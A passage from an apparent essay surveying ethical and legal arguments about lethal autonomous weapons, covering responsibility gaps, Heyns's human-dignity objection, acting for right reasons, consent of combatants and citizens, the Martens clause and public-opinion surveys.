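Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) made a similar argument about the law. It held that a court could hold a commander or operator directly liable for a crime only in the rare cases where that person intended to commit crimes with the weapon and was able to do so. Programmers and manufacturers might not foresee the wrongful act.

Heller replied in 2023 that the law reaches further. Anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is guilty, and so is anyone who launches it knowing that a crime is virtually certain to result. Recklessness is sometimes enough. The number of people involved in making and using the weapon matters little if at least one of them had the required state of mind. Suppose a weapon misclassifies police uniforms as military ones and kills several policemen. Even if the officer who launched it knew nothing about the flaw, a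 court could convict a programmer who had noticed it in testing.

If nobody was aware of the danger, nobody is guilty. But Heller pointed out that the same holds for a soldier who fires on an ambulance he honestly mistakes for a tank, or who kills a child because he mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade. On his reading of the law, an honest mistake is not a war crime even if it was grossly negligent. The relevant question is therefore whether machines would make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

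Heller treated command responsibility in the same way. This doctrine makes military commanders guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The guilty subordinate can be the machine's operator, though not the machine itself. Prosecutors may not need the operator's name, because the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Naser Orić in 2006 that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a unit or group under the commander's control. Heller found only one narrow gap specific to autonomous weapons, which arises when the guilty person cannot be identified and belongs to no military or civilian chain of command.

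The comparison with soldiers holds for mistakes but not for Sparrow's surrendering column. A soldier who knowingly bombed those men would be a war criminal, but if a machine did it and nobody was aware that it might, there would be no war criminal, because a machine cannot be one. Existing weapons do not knowingly do anything, however, so their wrongful strikes are closer to Heller's ambulance case than to Sparrow's massacre.

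The legal philosopher John Danaher argued that people look for someone to punish after a wrongful death, and that if a robot caused the death, they will find no fitting target. He called this a retribution gap. It could remain even if Himmelreich is right, since a commander who has to explain a reasonable risk does not deserve prison. It could also produce the injustice that Sparrow feared, if an angry public demanded an officer's conviction because it had no one else to punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers punishing the robot instead, but a bereaved family is unlikely to get much satisfaction from seeing today's drones punished.

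Compensation is easier to arrange. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, notes that after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians, the United States paid the victims' families even though he had acted outside the chain of command. A state could also compensate the families of people killed by a robot, but that would not satisfy a wish to see someone punished.

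### Fewer errors usually mean fewer gaps

So far the argument has been about deaths that should not have happened. In any war,

deaths with nobody to blame = wrongful deaths × the share of them for which nobody is to blame

A perfect machine would cause no wrongful deaths, so there would be none for anyone to answer for. Sparrow stipulated that his robot made no targeting error when it bombed the surrendering soldiers, but he meant that it had not mistaken them for anyone else. A perfect machine would have spared them, because the law protects soldiers who surrender. This version of the responsibility gap is therefore a capability-based argument, although it sounds like an argument from principle. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, likewise concluded from Simpson and Müller's work that the argument may depend on the state of technology.

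The objection need not weaken steadily as weapons improve, because the more reliable a weapon becomes, the more easily an officer can say that nobody expected it to fail. Suppose a crude weapon wrongly kills 100 people, and nobody is to blame for 30 of those deaths. Engineers then improve it so that it wrongly kills 50, but its failures are now so surprising that nobody is to blame for 40. The weapon is safer, but the gap, meaning the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame, has grown. If engineers improve it again until it wrongly kills ten, the gap can be at most ten. Someone who objects to the weapons only because of this gap could therefore have a stronger case for some years and then lose it.

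### Answering for lawful killings

Part of Sparrow's argument applies even if the machine makes no errors. He wanted someone to be responsible for the deaths of enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and he wanted relatives to be able to learn the reasons. An enemy soldier is usually a lawful target, so there may be nobody to blame for killing him, but someone can still be answerable, in the sense of owing an explanation to the people the death affects. A machine that struck only lawful targets would not meet this demand if no human could explain the deaths. The ICRC likewise asks for a person who can give a reason for each killing, and *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) later based a fuller argument on respect for the enemy.

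Leveringhaus describes a way to reject the demand. Some philosophers think whether killing is permitted depends on the target. On their view, a soldier who poses an unjust threat has lost his claim not to be killed, whether or not his killer can answer for the killing. This view doesn't excuse the bombing of the surrendering men, who threatened nobody, but it might justify everything a perfect machine does.

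One can reply that people may owe reasons even for things they are entitled to do. An employer who lawfully dismisses someone may still owe that person an explanation, but failing to give one does not usually make the dismissal wrong. Answerability may therefore be a better argument for a duty to investigate and explain deaths than for a ban on the weapon.

Suppose that before launching a weapon, an officer formally accepts responsibility for every attack it makes in a certain valley that night. The weapon lawfully kills a conscript, and his widow asks who killed him and why. The officer can tell her that he sent the weapon because troops were gathering there to attack a town, and that he knew it would fire on armed soldiers. He cannot tell her why it fired on her husband and not on the man beside him, but neither could an artillery officer who had shelled the valley.

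If the artillery officer's answer is good enough, accepting responsibility in advance can satisfy the demand, even with no human in the loop. It also largely avoids the injustice that worried Sparrow, because asking officers to explain their decisions does not punish them. If the widow has a right to know why someone chose her husband in particular, accepting responsibility in advance does not satisfy the demand. Neither does most shelling and bombing, which few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban.

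Accepting responsibility has to rest on knowledge. According to Davey (2016), some carmakers had offered in advance to accept strict liability for their self-driving cars, meaning they would pay for harm without proof of fault. A company can pay for a death it cannot explain, and an officer can accept punishment for one, but neither act gives the family a reason for the death. The philosopher Peter Asaro saw a further difference in that weapons, unlike cars, are meant to cause harm.

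Recent work differs over how much the officer needs to know and whether that knowledge is enough. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones, and argues that a weapon with no human in the loop can still extend its user's will and so remain under meaningful human control. By that test, the officer in the valley can answer for the conscript's death if he meant to attack armed soldiers there and knew that the weapon would do so, but not if he left the weapon to identify the enemy.

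Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, consider weapons that turn inputs into outputs in ways neither users nor developers can follow. They think that officers of good character and judgement can use these weapons responsibly if they know a minimum about how the weapons work. They recognise the danger that a weapon that fires by itself may kill an unarmed man whom the system wrongly flags as a threat, whereas a guard who checks the video can let him go.

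Their case for relying on officers has a hidden capability premise, that human judgement cannot be turned into code. They believe this partly because engineers would probably have coded it already if they could. Systems that learn from examples weaken that inference, as they weakened Human Rights Watch's similar premise. Their other reason for involving humans, that machines cannot be morally responsible, does not depend on accuracy. But even a wise officer can tell the widow little if he does not know what makes the weapon fire.

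The philosopher Seumas Miller argued in 2025 that the people involved with an autonomous weapon are collectively responsible for it. He would still prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, so in his view finding responsible people is not enough to make a weapon acceptable.

Officers may also accept responsibility only as a formality. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, warns that commanders may use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement, under pressure from rivals who seem to decide faster. An officer who signs for a hundred launches a night may not think about any of them, much as some officers approve a machine's targets without checking. Better accuracy could encourage this habit, because people will ask officers for reasons less often if there are fewer bad strikes.

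## Christof Heyns's UN report and the objection from human dignity

The objection from human dignity concerns the person killed, not whether someone on the side that fired can be held responsible. Its supporters believe that a machine's decision to kill a soldier wrongs him even if he is a lawful target, the shot hurts nobody else and an officer has accepted responsibility.

Christof Heyns put this objection to governments in 2013 as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings. On 30 May he addressed the Human Rights Council in Geneva, where he warned states of "mechanical slaughter" and called for a "collective pause". According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international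 forum.

In his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns proposed that each state stop testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using lethal autonomous weapons until states agreed on an international framework. Meanwhile, a panel of experts in fields from robotics and military operations to philosophy would report within a year. He did not ask for a permanent ban, and many of his reasons were practical, such as the difficulty of recognising a surrender and the danger of hacking.

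Heyns also wrote that it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if someone proved that the weapons saved lives on average. He called this "an overriding consideration", because if it is wrong, no level of technical competence can justify it. This fits awkwardly with his demand elsewhere in the report that anyone who wants to deploy the weapons must first show that a specific use is acceptable. Evidence of good performance cannot meet that demand if letting machines decide is wrong however well they perform. He could leave the question open in 2013, since doubt is enough to justify a pause. By 2017 he had concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should never be allowed to kill people.

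### The machine that would save lives

In his 2017 article, Heyns considered the hardest case for his view, in which machines clearly choose targets better than people do. He admitted that very large numbers of lives might be at stake, asked whether defenders of human rights would really give them up for "vague considerations such as dignity", and answered yes.

Heyns compared autonomous weapons with torture, which human rights law forbids even where it might save lives. The comparison shows that saving lives does not settle every moral question. But a ban on torture protects the prisoner, whereas a human may still lawfully shoot the enemy soldier if autonomous weapons are banned. Where those weapons would have saved civilians, the ban also leads to civilian deaths.

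Heyns also cited a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of the people on board. But under that law the state would have killed innocent passengers to save people on the ground, whereas a state that used a more accurate weapon would kill fewer innocent people.

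Heyns made a better point about the same case, which was that Parliament had decided in advance that a certain category of people could be killed, while those people were still hypothetical. He objected to mandatory death sentences for the same reason, because they prevent a judge from considering whether a particular prisoner should die. People who program or launch an autonomous weapon likewise set the terms for killing before they know the circumstances.

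Heyns gave three reasons why the choice was not simply between the lives of civilians and the dignity of soldiers. First, machines would still make errors, and there might be nobody to answer for them. Second, he argued that killing without human deliberation was arbitrary and so violated the right to life of even lawful targets. Third, the people in whose name the machine killed would lose the chance to make a moral choice. A perfect machine would remove the first concern. The other two depend on why human deliberation matters, and opponents of the weapons have given at least four reasons why it does.

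### Turning a person into data

Heyns himself argued that an autonomous weapon turns its target into an object to destroy. The software processes the target as ones and zeros and does not distinguish his death from that of anyone else within range. The target also has nobody to plead with. Heyns conceded that people under attack in modern wars seldom have a real chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity, but he thought the hope of doing so mattered and that these weapons would end it.

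Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from the law, arguing in 2012 that the laws of war implicitly require a human to decide to use lethal force. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that Asaro thought these laws quite unlike the rules of chess, because someone has to interpret them. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for example, an attacker must ask whether the person's actions did enough harm, whether they caused it directly, and whether the person meant to help one side against the other. Asaro held that justice requires a human to weigh such evidence, consider other explanations and reach an informed opinion.

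Part of this is a capability-based argument, since a machine might learn to interpret evidence well. The rest is about authority. Heyns argued that nobody can delegate a power they do not have, and that people have no power to kill without applying their minds to the decision. A general therefore cannot hand that decision to a machine, however good the machine is.

Existing weapons do not recognise people either. A shell hits whoever is in its path, a landmine responds to pressure, and nobody on the ground can plead with the crew of a bomber at night. A soldier looking through a thermal sight sees only a patch of heat. Saxton, a critic whose work Sharkey reviews, pointed out that war generally compromises human dignity because commanders sacrifice people for military objectives. He did not think a weapon's autonomy was enough to make it an affront to dignity.

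The difference is that the soldier knows the patch is a person. Before a crew shells a trench, someone has usually judged that there are men in it and that the attack has to kill them. When an autonomous weapon finds a trench nobody knew about, perhaps nobody has made that judgment about the men inside. If that is what troubles Heyns, it doesn't matter that the weapon represents people as ones and zeros. His objection is then that no human judged these deaths necessary, which applies to landmines as much as to drones. He seems to have accepted this, since his 2013 report lists the lack of human judgment among the reasons for banning landmines.

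Another objection is that a dead man is not affected by whether a person or a machine decided to kill him. Heyns replied that the living know they could be killed this way, and that how a life ends affects the meaning of that life. He added that the laws of war protect the dignity of the dead. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that dignity ends at death. But it does not show that being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a person, and a conscript may fear a vengeful enemy more than a drone.

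### Respect between enemies

Sparrow took the idea of killing someone respectfully from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person, we must treat him as a person and not just as part of a situation. On this view, the rule of distinction is a way of respecting people as well as reducing deaths. A soldier who asks whether the man in front of him is a combatant acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked, and so treats him as a person even if the soldier concludes that he may shoot.

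If an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody asks this question about the person it kills. Sparrow thought this explained why so many people find "killer robots" disturbing, but he also saw that the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool, the relationship that matters is between its victims and the officer who launched it. That officer does not know whom the robot will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, who it will kill has not even been settled. If an officer can respect the people killed by these weapons, it is hard to see why he could not respect those killed by a robot.

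The strong form of Sparrow's argument therefore applies only to a machine that is enough of an agent for the killing to count as its own, but not enough of one to respect the person it kills. Sparrow thought some machines might be like this, because the more their supporters praise their ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to regard them as tools. But he conceded that at least some of the weapons under development in 2016 would probably have no agency at all.

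For those weapons, Sparrow relied on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. The duty to treat the dead with respect hardly changes between societies, though they differ on what counts as mutilation. Sparrow argued that sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt, because most people now see it that way. He cited a survey that found strong public hostility to the weapons.

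Defenders of the weapons say a missile kills in the same way whether a robot or a crewed helicopter fires it. Sparrow answered that the officer launches the robot, not the missile, so the robot is the means of killing and people may judge it as one.

The survey is weak support, since people may be hostile to killer robots simply because they expect them to malfunction. Sparrow admitted that his case was much weaker than critics of the weapons would like, but he thought it strong enough to justify a treaty. His argument also depends on conventions, which change. Many people once considered chemical weapons legitimate too, and came to see them as evil only after a long argument. But if armies use autonomous weapons every day for twenty years, people may stop seeing them as an insult to the dead, and Sparrow's argument would then fail even if the machines had not improved.

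### Killing for the right reasons

Suppose a soldier joins the army because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members. He obeys every order and shoots only lawful targets. Most people would still find something wrong with what he does. In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used a case like this to argue that it matters morally why someone kills, not just whom they kill.

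They then granted that autonomous weapons might one day make moral decisions as well as people do, but objected that a machine would still not be acting for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier who behaves correctly but is unmoved by the considerations that make his behaviour correct. They accepted that machines making far fewer mistakes than soldiers could outweigh this objection.

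Real soldiers do not always kill for good reasons either; some kill out of hatred or panic. Young (2022) argued in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reason but might not. Only ideal troops would be preferable to the weapon on these grounds, and even then the weapon might be the better choice if it saved lives.

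Whether Young is right depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose soldiers lawfully kill 100 people, 90 of them for good reasons and ten out of hatred, while a machine would kill the same 100 for no reason. If killing for no reason is morally neutral, the machine avoids ten bad killings. If it is bad in itself, the machine commits 100 killings that are bad in one way and the soldiers commit ten that are bad in another. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser believed it was bad in itself, so pointing to hateful soldiers does not refute them, but it does show that they need to explain why an absence of reasons is so bad.

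The right reasons could also be those of the officer who launches the weapon, just as the reasons for firing a bullet are those of the person who fires it. This works if the weapon is a tool, as in the second half of Sparrow's argument. It works less well if the weapon makes its own moral decisions, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser supposed, because the officer's reasons for launching it may not be reasons for killing the particular people it selects. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, the philosopher James Simpson (2024) considers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument unsound even in principle.

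### The soldier who does not fire

In December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, caught up with a badly damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other German aircraft would not fire on it. Heyns used the story to show that killing in war has to pass two tests. The attack has to be legal, and then a human has to think it necessary, but an autonomous weapon removes the second test.

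Leveringhaus based an argument on the same freedom. A human with a weapon can always choose not to use it, out of pity or for no reason he can explain, but a machine with a lawful target and an instruction to attack has no such choice. Leveringhaus argued that giving the task to a machine therefore removes something valuable from the act of killing, even if the people it kills have no right to be spared.

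Humans can refrain from lawful killings but can also commit unlawful ones, and Heyns acknowledged that soldiers are capable of depravity. He worried, however, that engineers would build machines to meet the legal minimum for soldiers, and that such machines could never do better. He also expected the arms market to favour weapons that used as much force as the law allowed.

Engineers could, however, build a fighter drone with a rule against attacking crippled bombers. It would spare every one it recognised, while most pilots in Stigler's position would probably have fired. Leveringhaus can reply that the drone is no more merciful than a gun that jams, but he would then be valuing something other than the lives of the bomber's crew.

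Gunners also lose the freedom to reconsider once they have fired, but a shell lands within a minute or so, while a drone may hunt for hours after anyone can call it back. This is a difference of degree, and a drone that an operator could recall at any time would largely avoid the objection.

### What people mean by dignity

Critics also complain that the word "dignity" has no clear meaning. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose arguments Sharkey sets out, objected that writers use it for the whole of morality, or just to express disgust. He thought dignity belonged to individuals and consisted of a few basic rights, including the right to a minimum of freedom and the rights not to be severely humiliated or treated merely as a means to other people's ends.

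By this standard, a machine's decision to kill does not in itself humiliate anyone. Birnbacher agreed that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians by keeping them in constant dread, but remote-controlled drones and missiles can do that too. He was less concerned about soldiers because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though the second reason hardly applies to conscripts.

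Other meanings of dignity lead to other conclusions. If dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, a robot cannot take it away, although the people who send the robot may fail to respect it. If it is a high rank that every human now shares, a person might find it degrading to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop suggested this reading on an ICRC blog, but noted that opponents of the weapons do not argue this way and recommended leaving the word "dignity" out of the debate.

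Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, but that other weapons do too. She preferred the capability-based argument that machines cannot apply the rules of distinction and proportionality, and saw no good reason to expect that they ever could. That argument is clearer, but anyone who relies on it alone will have no objection left if machines become able to apply those rules.

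The vagueness of "dignity" matters less than the critics suggest, because all four arguments can be made without the word. Heyns could say that no human judged the death necessary, Sparrow that the killing shows contempt, Purves and his colleagues that the killer did not act for a moral reason, and Leveringhaus that nobody was free to show mercy. These are separate arguments, so rejecting one does not answer the others.

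### If a machine could act for moral reasons

All four arguments would still apply to a machine that made no targeting errors, because each starts from the assumption that the machine hits a lawful target. Only a few supporting points would no longer apply, such as Heyns's worry about errors and Asaro's doubt that a machine could interpret the law.

A harder test is to imagine a machine that could also act for moral reasons. It would understand what a death means to the person who dies and to his family, and would kill only because it judged this necessary to protect others. It could listen to a plea, and might sometimes hold its fire out of pity. No weapon is like this, though computer programs can already produce moral reasons in fluent prose. People disagree about whether a program could ever act on those reasons. The Gradient's essay on punishing robots argues that a useful military robot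 would need to make moral distinctions and respond properly when people blame it, but a robot might do both without acting for moral reasons.

The argument from right reasons would fail against a machine that could act for those reasons, because it objects only to a killer that lacks them. It therefore rests on an unstated premise about capability, although the missing capability is moral rather than technical. Heyns's complaint that an "unthinking entity" calculates the target's death rests on a similar premise, since it would not apply to a machine that thinks about the target. The strong form of Sparrow's argument would also fail if a robot could respect its victim, because the robot would then have the relationship with the victim that Sparrow found missing.

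Leveringhaus's argument would no longer count against the machine if he only wants the killer to be free to show mercy, since the machine now has that freedom. If he wants a human to have it, the argument stands, but he has to explain why a human's mercy is worth more than a machine's. Sparrow's argument from convention would hold for as long as people regarded death by robot as degrading, which they might do whatever the robot was like inside.

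The most defensible version of the dignity objection is about the people who send the machine. They want someone dead, and they owe it to him to consider, as far as they can, whether he has to die. They cannot delegate this duty to someone or something else, just as a man cannot apologise to his brother by having a stranger do it. The machine may reach the right answer for the right reasons, but the people who wanted the killing still have not considered the question themselves. This version combines Asaro's point about delegation with Heyns's belief that a human must take the decision and take responsibility for each life lost, and it does not rely on any premise about what machines cannot do.

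Heyns makes the idea easier to accept by mentioning that courts around the world are reluctant to try people in their absence. A court that did so might reach the right verdict, but it would still have failed to face the accused.

A critic of this version of the objection can ask why sending a human subordinate is any better. A president who orders an invasion does not consider each enemy soldier either, but leaves that to the troops. Defenders of the objection have to say that the troops belong to the community doing the killing, so when a private considers whether to shoot, one of "us" has considered it. A machine that could act for moral reasons might one day have some claim to belong too. Until then their answer is reasonable, but it depends on an idea of collective action that many people do not share. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral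 Equality of Combatants* that critics of the weapons have struggled to explain why death by machine should be morally different.

Defenders of the dignity objection also have to apply it consistently to older weapons. Heyns required that someone deliberate at some level about whether the force is necessary in that case, but not that a human consider every shot. That permits shelling a known position, but it is hard to reconcile with mines or with a missile that searches a wide area for a target. Sparrow noted that comparing robots with such weapons might make people less comfortable with the weapons rather than more comfortable with robots.

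### What it would cost

Anyone who holds this view has to accept that it may lead to more civilian deaths. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 post on the Blog of the APA, argues instead that there are strong moral reasons to continue developing the weapons, and opposes a ban for now.

Heyns's view gives up only the advantage that a machine acting alone would have over a human using the same technology, which is smaller than its advantage over an unaided soldier. He had no objection to machines that help people aim, and thought commanders might have a duty to use them. He would probably even have allowed a weapon to enter a building and kill one military commander whom a human had identified, if it struck soon after launch, because this could spare civilians in the building whom a bomb would kill.

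Suppose that in a month of fighting, unaided soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians, soldiers with the best software would kill seven, and a machine acting alone would kill five. Requiring a human decision then leads to two additional civilian deaths a month, or 120 over a five-year war. If the same fighting lawfully kills 200 enemy soldiers a month, one additional civilian dies for every hundred soldiers whose deaths a human has considered. If engineers then perfect the machine so that it wrongly kills nobody, the requirement leads to seven additional deaths a month, or 420 over the war. Better machines do not weaken this form of the dignity argument, but they can increase the number of civilians who die because a human must decide.

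Sparrow rejected this kind of arithmetic for machines that make errors. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three, and Sparrow thought it wrong to deploy a machine that would predictably do the same. This argument is a reason to refuse an inaccurate machine, but not a perfect one.

Heyns also feared that if machines did the killing, people would have less reason to prevent wars, because societies learn to hate war partly from those who have fought in one. If he was right, a ban could prevent more deaths than it caused. But this is a prediction about how often wars happen, and the dignity argument is supposed to hold even if the prediction is wrong.

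The remaining question is how much weight to give the obligation. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that the machine could save enough civilian lives to outweigh their objection. Heyns recognised no such number, so he would have had to reject the machine whether it saved two lives a month or two thousand. Many people might accept his position in the first case, but far fewer would in the second.

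## Consent of soldiers and the public, in argument and in survey experiments

Heyns objected to letting a machine decide to kill a soldier, even if it were more accurate than a human. He objected for the soldier's sake, and his reasons did not depend on whether anyone had consented to the machine's use. Other writers argue from consent. They think killing in war is permissible only on terms that the people involved have accepted, or that we can reasonably treat them as having accepted, and they doubt that those terms cover a machine that picks its own targets.

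Three groups' consent to an autonomous weapon might matter: the enemy soldiers it will attack, the soldiers who have to fight beside it, and the citizens who pay for it and in whose name it kills. Any of these groups could accept the weapon while the others refused it, so an argument about one group may not apply to the rest.

### What enemy soldiers accept from one another

Shooting a stranger is normally murder, but most people think a soldier who shoots an enemy soldier in battle does not wrong him. Skerker and colleagues base an objection to autonomous weapons on one explanation of this. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to attack each other, whichever side is in the right.

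They explain the doctrine by comparing soldiers with the police. Everyone has a right not to be seized and locked up, but the police could not protect anybody if every suspect could insist on it. We can therefore treat people as having ceded part of that right to officers who follow the rules. Tourists have to obey the local police for the same reason, because foreigners have rights that need protecting too. In war, each army protects its own people, and it could not do so if enemy soldiers kept their full right not to be attacked. Soldiers on both sides therefore cede that right to each other. In return, they gain permission to fight, and the rules protect them from needless suffering. A system that gave this permission only to the just side would not work, because no international body can settle which side that is and enforce its ruling.

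Soldiers do not expressly agree to these terms. Skerker and colleagues argue that volunteers accept them by taking on the role of soldier, and they leave conscripts to a more complex argument. Volunteers do not give up their right to life altogether, because then anyone could permissibly kill them. An enemy who kills a volunteer wantonly still wrongs him, and so does a civilian who shoots him while he is following the rules.

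On this account, the soldier has not ceded any right to a machine either. Someone permitted to kill may choose not to, so only someone who can weigh that choice can hold the permission. Skerker and colleagues think this takes more than following rules. The holder must understand that moral rules differ in kind from the rules of a game, and must grasp how much a life matters to the person living it. People can grasp this because they have projects of their own and know that they will die. A machine might copy every correct decision without this understanding, so a soldier could not cede his right to it, just as he could not cede it to a trained dog.

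The officer who launches the weapon has permission to attack but cannot pass that permission on to the weapon. Skerker and colleagues compare the officer with an accountant who may read a client's financial papers but may not send them to another firm. A wounded volunteer can therefore reasonably resent an officer who sent a machine to shoot him, but not an enemy soldier who shot him.

Greater accuracy would not answer this objection because, on this view, a machine without permission wrongs every soldier it attacks. But the objection, like some of the arguments from dignity, might not apply to a machine capable of moral reasoning, because Skerker and colleagues hold that soldiers cede their right to anyone with that capacity, human or not.

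### Whether the weapon is a party or a tool

The best objection, which a journal referee raised to Skerker and colleagues, is a dilemma. If the weapon is simple, it is a tool, and the officer is the attacker, as he would be with a rifle. He does not wrong enemy soldiers, because they have already ceded their right to him. If the weapon is sophisticated enough to obey the moral rules of war, it must understand what lives are worth, and soldiers can cede their right to it as well.

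Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons, but argue that a sophisticated one could obey the rules of war better than soldiers just by seeing more and reacting faster, without understanding why the rules matter. Soldiers, they say, may break the rules because they mistake a camera for a gun, misjudge how much harm an attack would justify, or know what to do but react too slowly.

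This reply shows that a machine could follow the rules well without moral understanding, but not that the machine, rather than the officer, would be the one attacking. A good gunsight also helps a soldier see and aim, and nobody thinks it needs the enemy's consent. Skerker and colleagues' concession about simple weapons also matters in practice, because it probably covers every autonomous weapon now in use, from landmines to loitering munitions.

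Another objection to Skerker and colleagues' argument is that soldiers might permit enemy officers to use autonomous weapons, just as a patient can let her surgeon use a robot even though the robot itself cannot hold a permission. Whether soldiers would accept such a term depends partly on how well the weapons work. If human troops shot four out of every hundred soldiers who tried to surrender, and machines would shoot only one, a volunteer who did not know whether he would ever have to surrender would have a good reason to prefer that both sides use the machines. Skerker and colleagues cannot easily dismiss this reason, because they derive the terms of war partly from what benefits soldiers on both sides.

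They aim to explain why so many people find the idea of killing by robot grotesque, which is a more modest goal than seeking a ban. They take no position on whether the objection outweighs the lives a machine might save, and one of the three does not share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death at the hands of a terrorist. All three suspect that the aversion comes from how soldiers, and perhaps the public, understand soldiering as a profession.

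### The soldiers who would fight beside it

If that suspicion is right, soldiers should dislike the weapons at least as much as civilians do, and some evidence suggests they do. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. According to the politics site Good Authority, those troops' families were more likely to support the weapons than the troops themselves. Perhaps the families thought mainly about keeping their relatives out of danger.

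The troops may have had reasons other than a code they share with the enemy. They know how often equipment fails, and they would be nearby when it did. Horowitz mentions that an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003 and that nobody was held personally accountable. More accurate machines would remove the worry about such failures.

Soldiers usually cannot veto their equipment. By enlisting, a volunteer agrees to serve with whatever lawful weapons the army issues. Soldiers' opposition to a weapon is therefore better treated as expert evidence about it than as a refusal of consent that could settle the matter.

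### Two accounts of authority

Citizens are in a different position from soldiers because, in a democracy, the armed forces act on citizens' authority. Philosophers disagree about where authority comes from, and their two main answers have opposite implications for whether an accurate machine could legitimately make lethal decisions.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a decider has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. An officer already has reasons to attack enemy fighters and to spare civilians. On this view, if a machine tells them apart more reliably than he can, he acts better on those reasons by accepting its judgement. He should also stop reconsidering each case himself, because that would reintroduce his own errors. A machine could therefore have authority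 because it is accurate. It might have authority over a tired lieutenant but not over an experienced observer, and at sea but not in a town.

Raz later added the condition that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Most people, for example, would not let a program choose whom they marry, even if its matches lasted longer. Someone who thinks killing is also a decision people must make for themselves can accept the rest of Raz's account and still object to a machine making it. For someone without that belief, an objection based on Raz's account is purely capability-based.

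His account also does not show that the man in the trench has accepted anything. It gives the officer a reason to defer to the machine, since the officer decides better with its help, but the man is being shot at, and no one is asking him to follow directives.

On procedural accounts, authority depends on how someone obtained the power to decide, for example through the consent of the people subject to it or a fair vote in which each of them had an equal say. A retired judge cannot send anybody to prison, even if she is wiser than the one now on the bench. David Estlund, a philosopher who defends democratic authority, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people may rule because they know best. By the same reasoning, a machine does not gain authority by selecting targets better than any officer.

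A procedural objection to autonomous weapons would therefore still apply if the machines were perfect, but a vote can remove it. If a parliament openly debated the weapons and approved them, citizens who cared only about procedure would have no objection left. To oppose the weapons, they would need a capability-based argument, such as that the weapons are inaccurate. Even if voters can authorise only officials whom they can later remove, they can remove the minister who bought the weapon, as they can with any other weapon.

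A parliamentary vote would not establish the consent of enemy soldiers, who have no part in it. Skerker and colleagues therefore needed a separate account of what soldiers accept from each other.

### The Martens clause

International law gives some weight to opinion beyond any one country's voters. The Martens clause first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare, and states repeated it in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

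The Martens Clause is useful to opponents of autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with those weapons. Human Rights Watch invoked it in *Losing Humanity*, arguing that a weapon the public finds abhorrent may be unlawful for that reason. Some lawyers think the clause can by itself make a weapon unlawful, while others read it only as a reminder that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies.

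The clause also does not specify how to determine what the public conscience is. Campaigners often cite polls. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports answers from 18,795 people, of whom 61 per cent opposed the weapons and 22 per cent supported them. Opinion varied considerably between countries. In India, 50 per cent supported the weapons and 37 per cent opposed them, while Israelis were evenly split.

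Many of these people, like those in the survey Sparrow cited, may object only because they fear malfunctions. If so, the public conscience may condemn autonomous weapons today but accept them once they improve. Researchers have tried to test this by varying what they tell people about the weapons before asking their opinion.

### Horowitz and Carpenter on asking the question fairly

When Carpenter's 2013 survey asked American adults how they felt about autonomous weapons, without describing a situation, about 55 per cent were opposed. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of her question with a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit and did not represent the country. Without further information, 48 per cent were opposed, 38 per cent were in favour and the rest were unsure. He told other respondents to assume that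 the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and found less opposition. He concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

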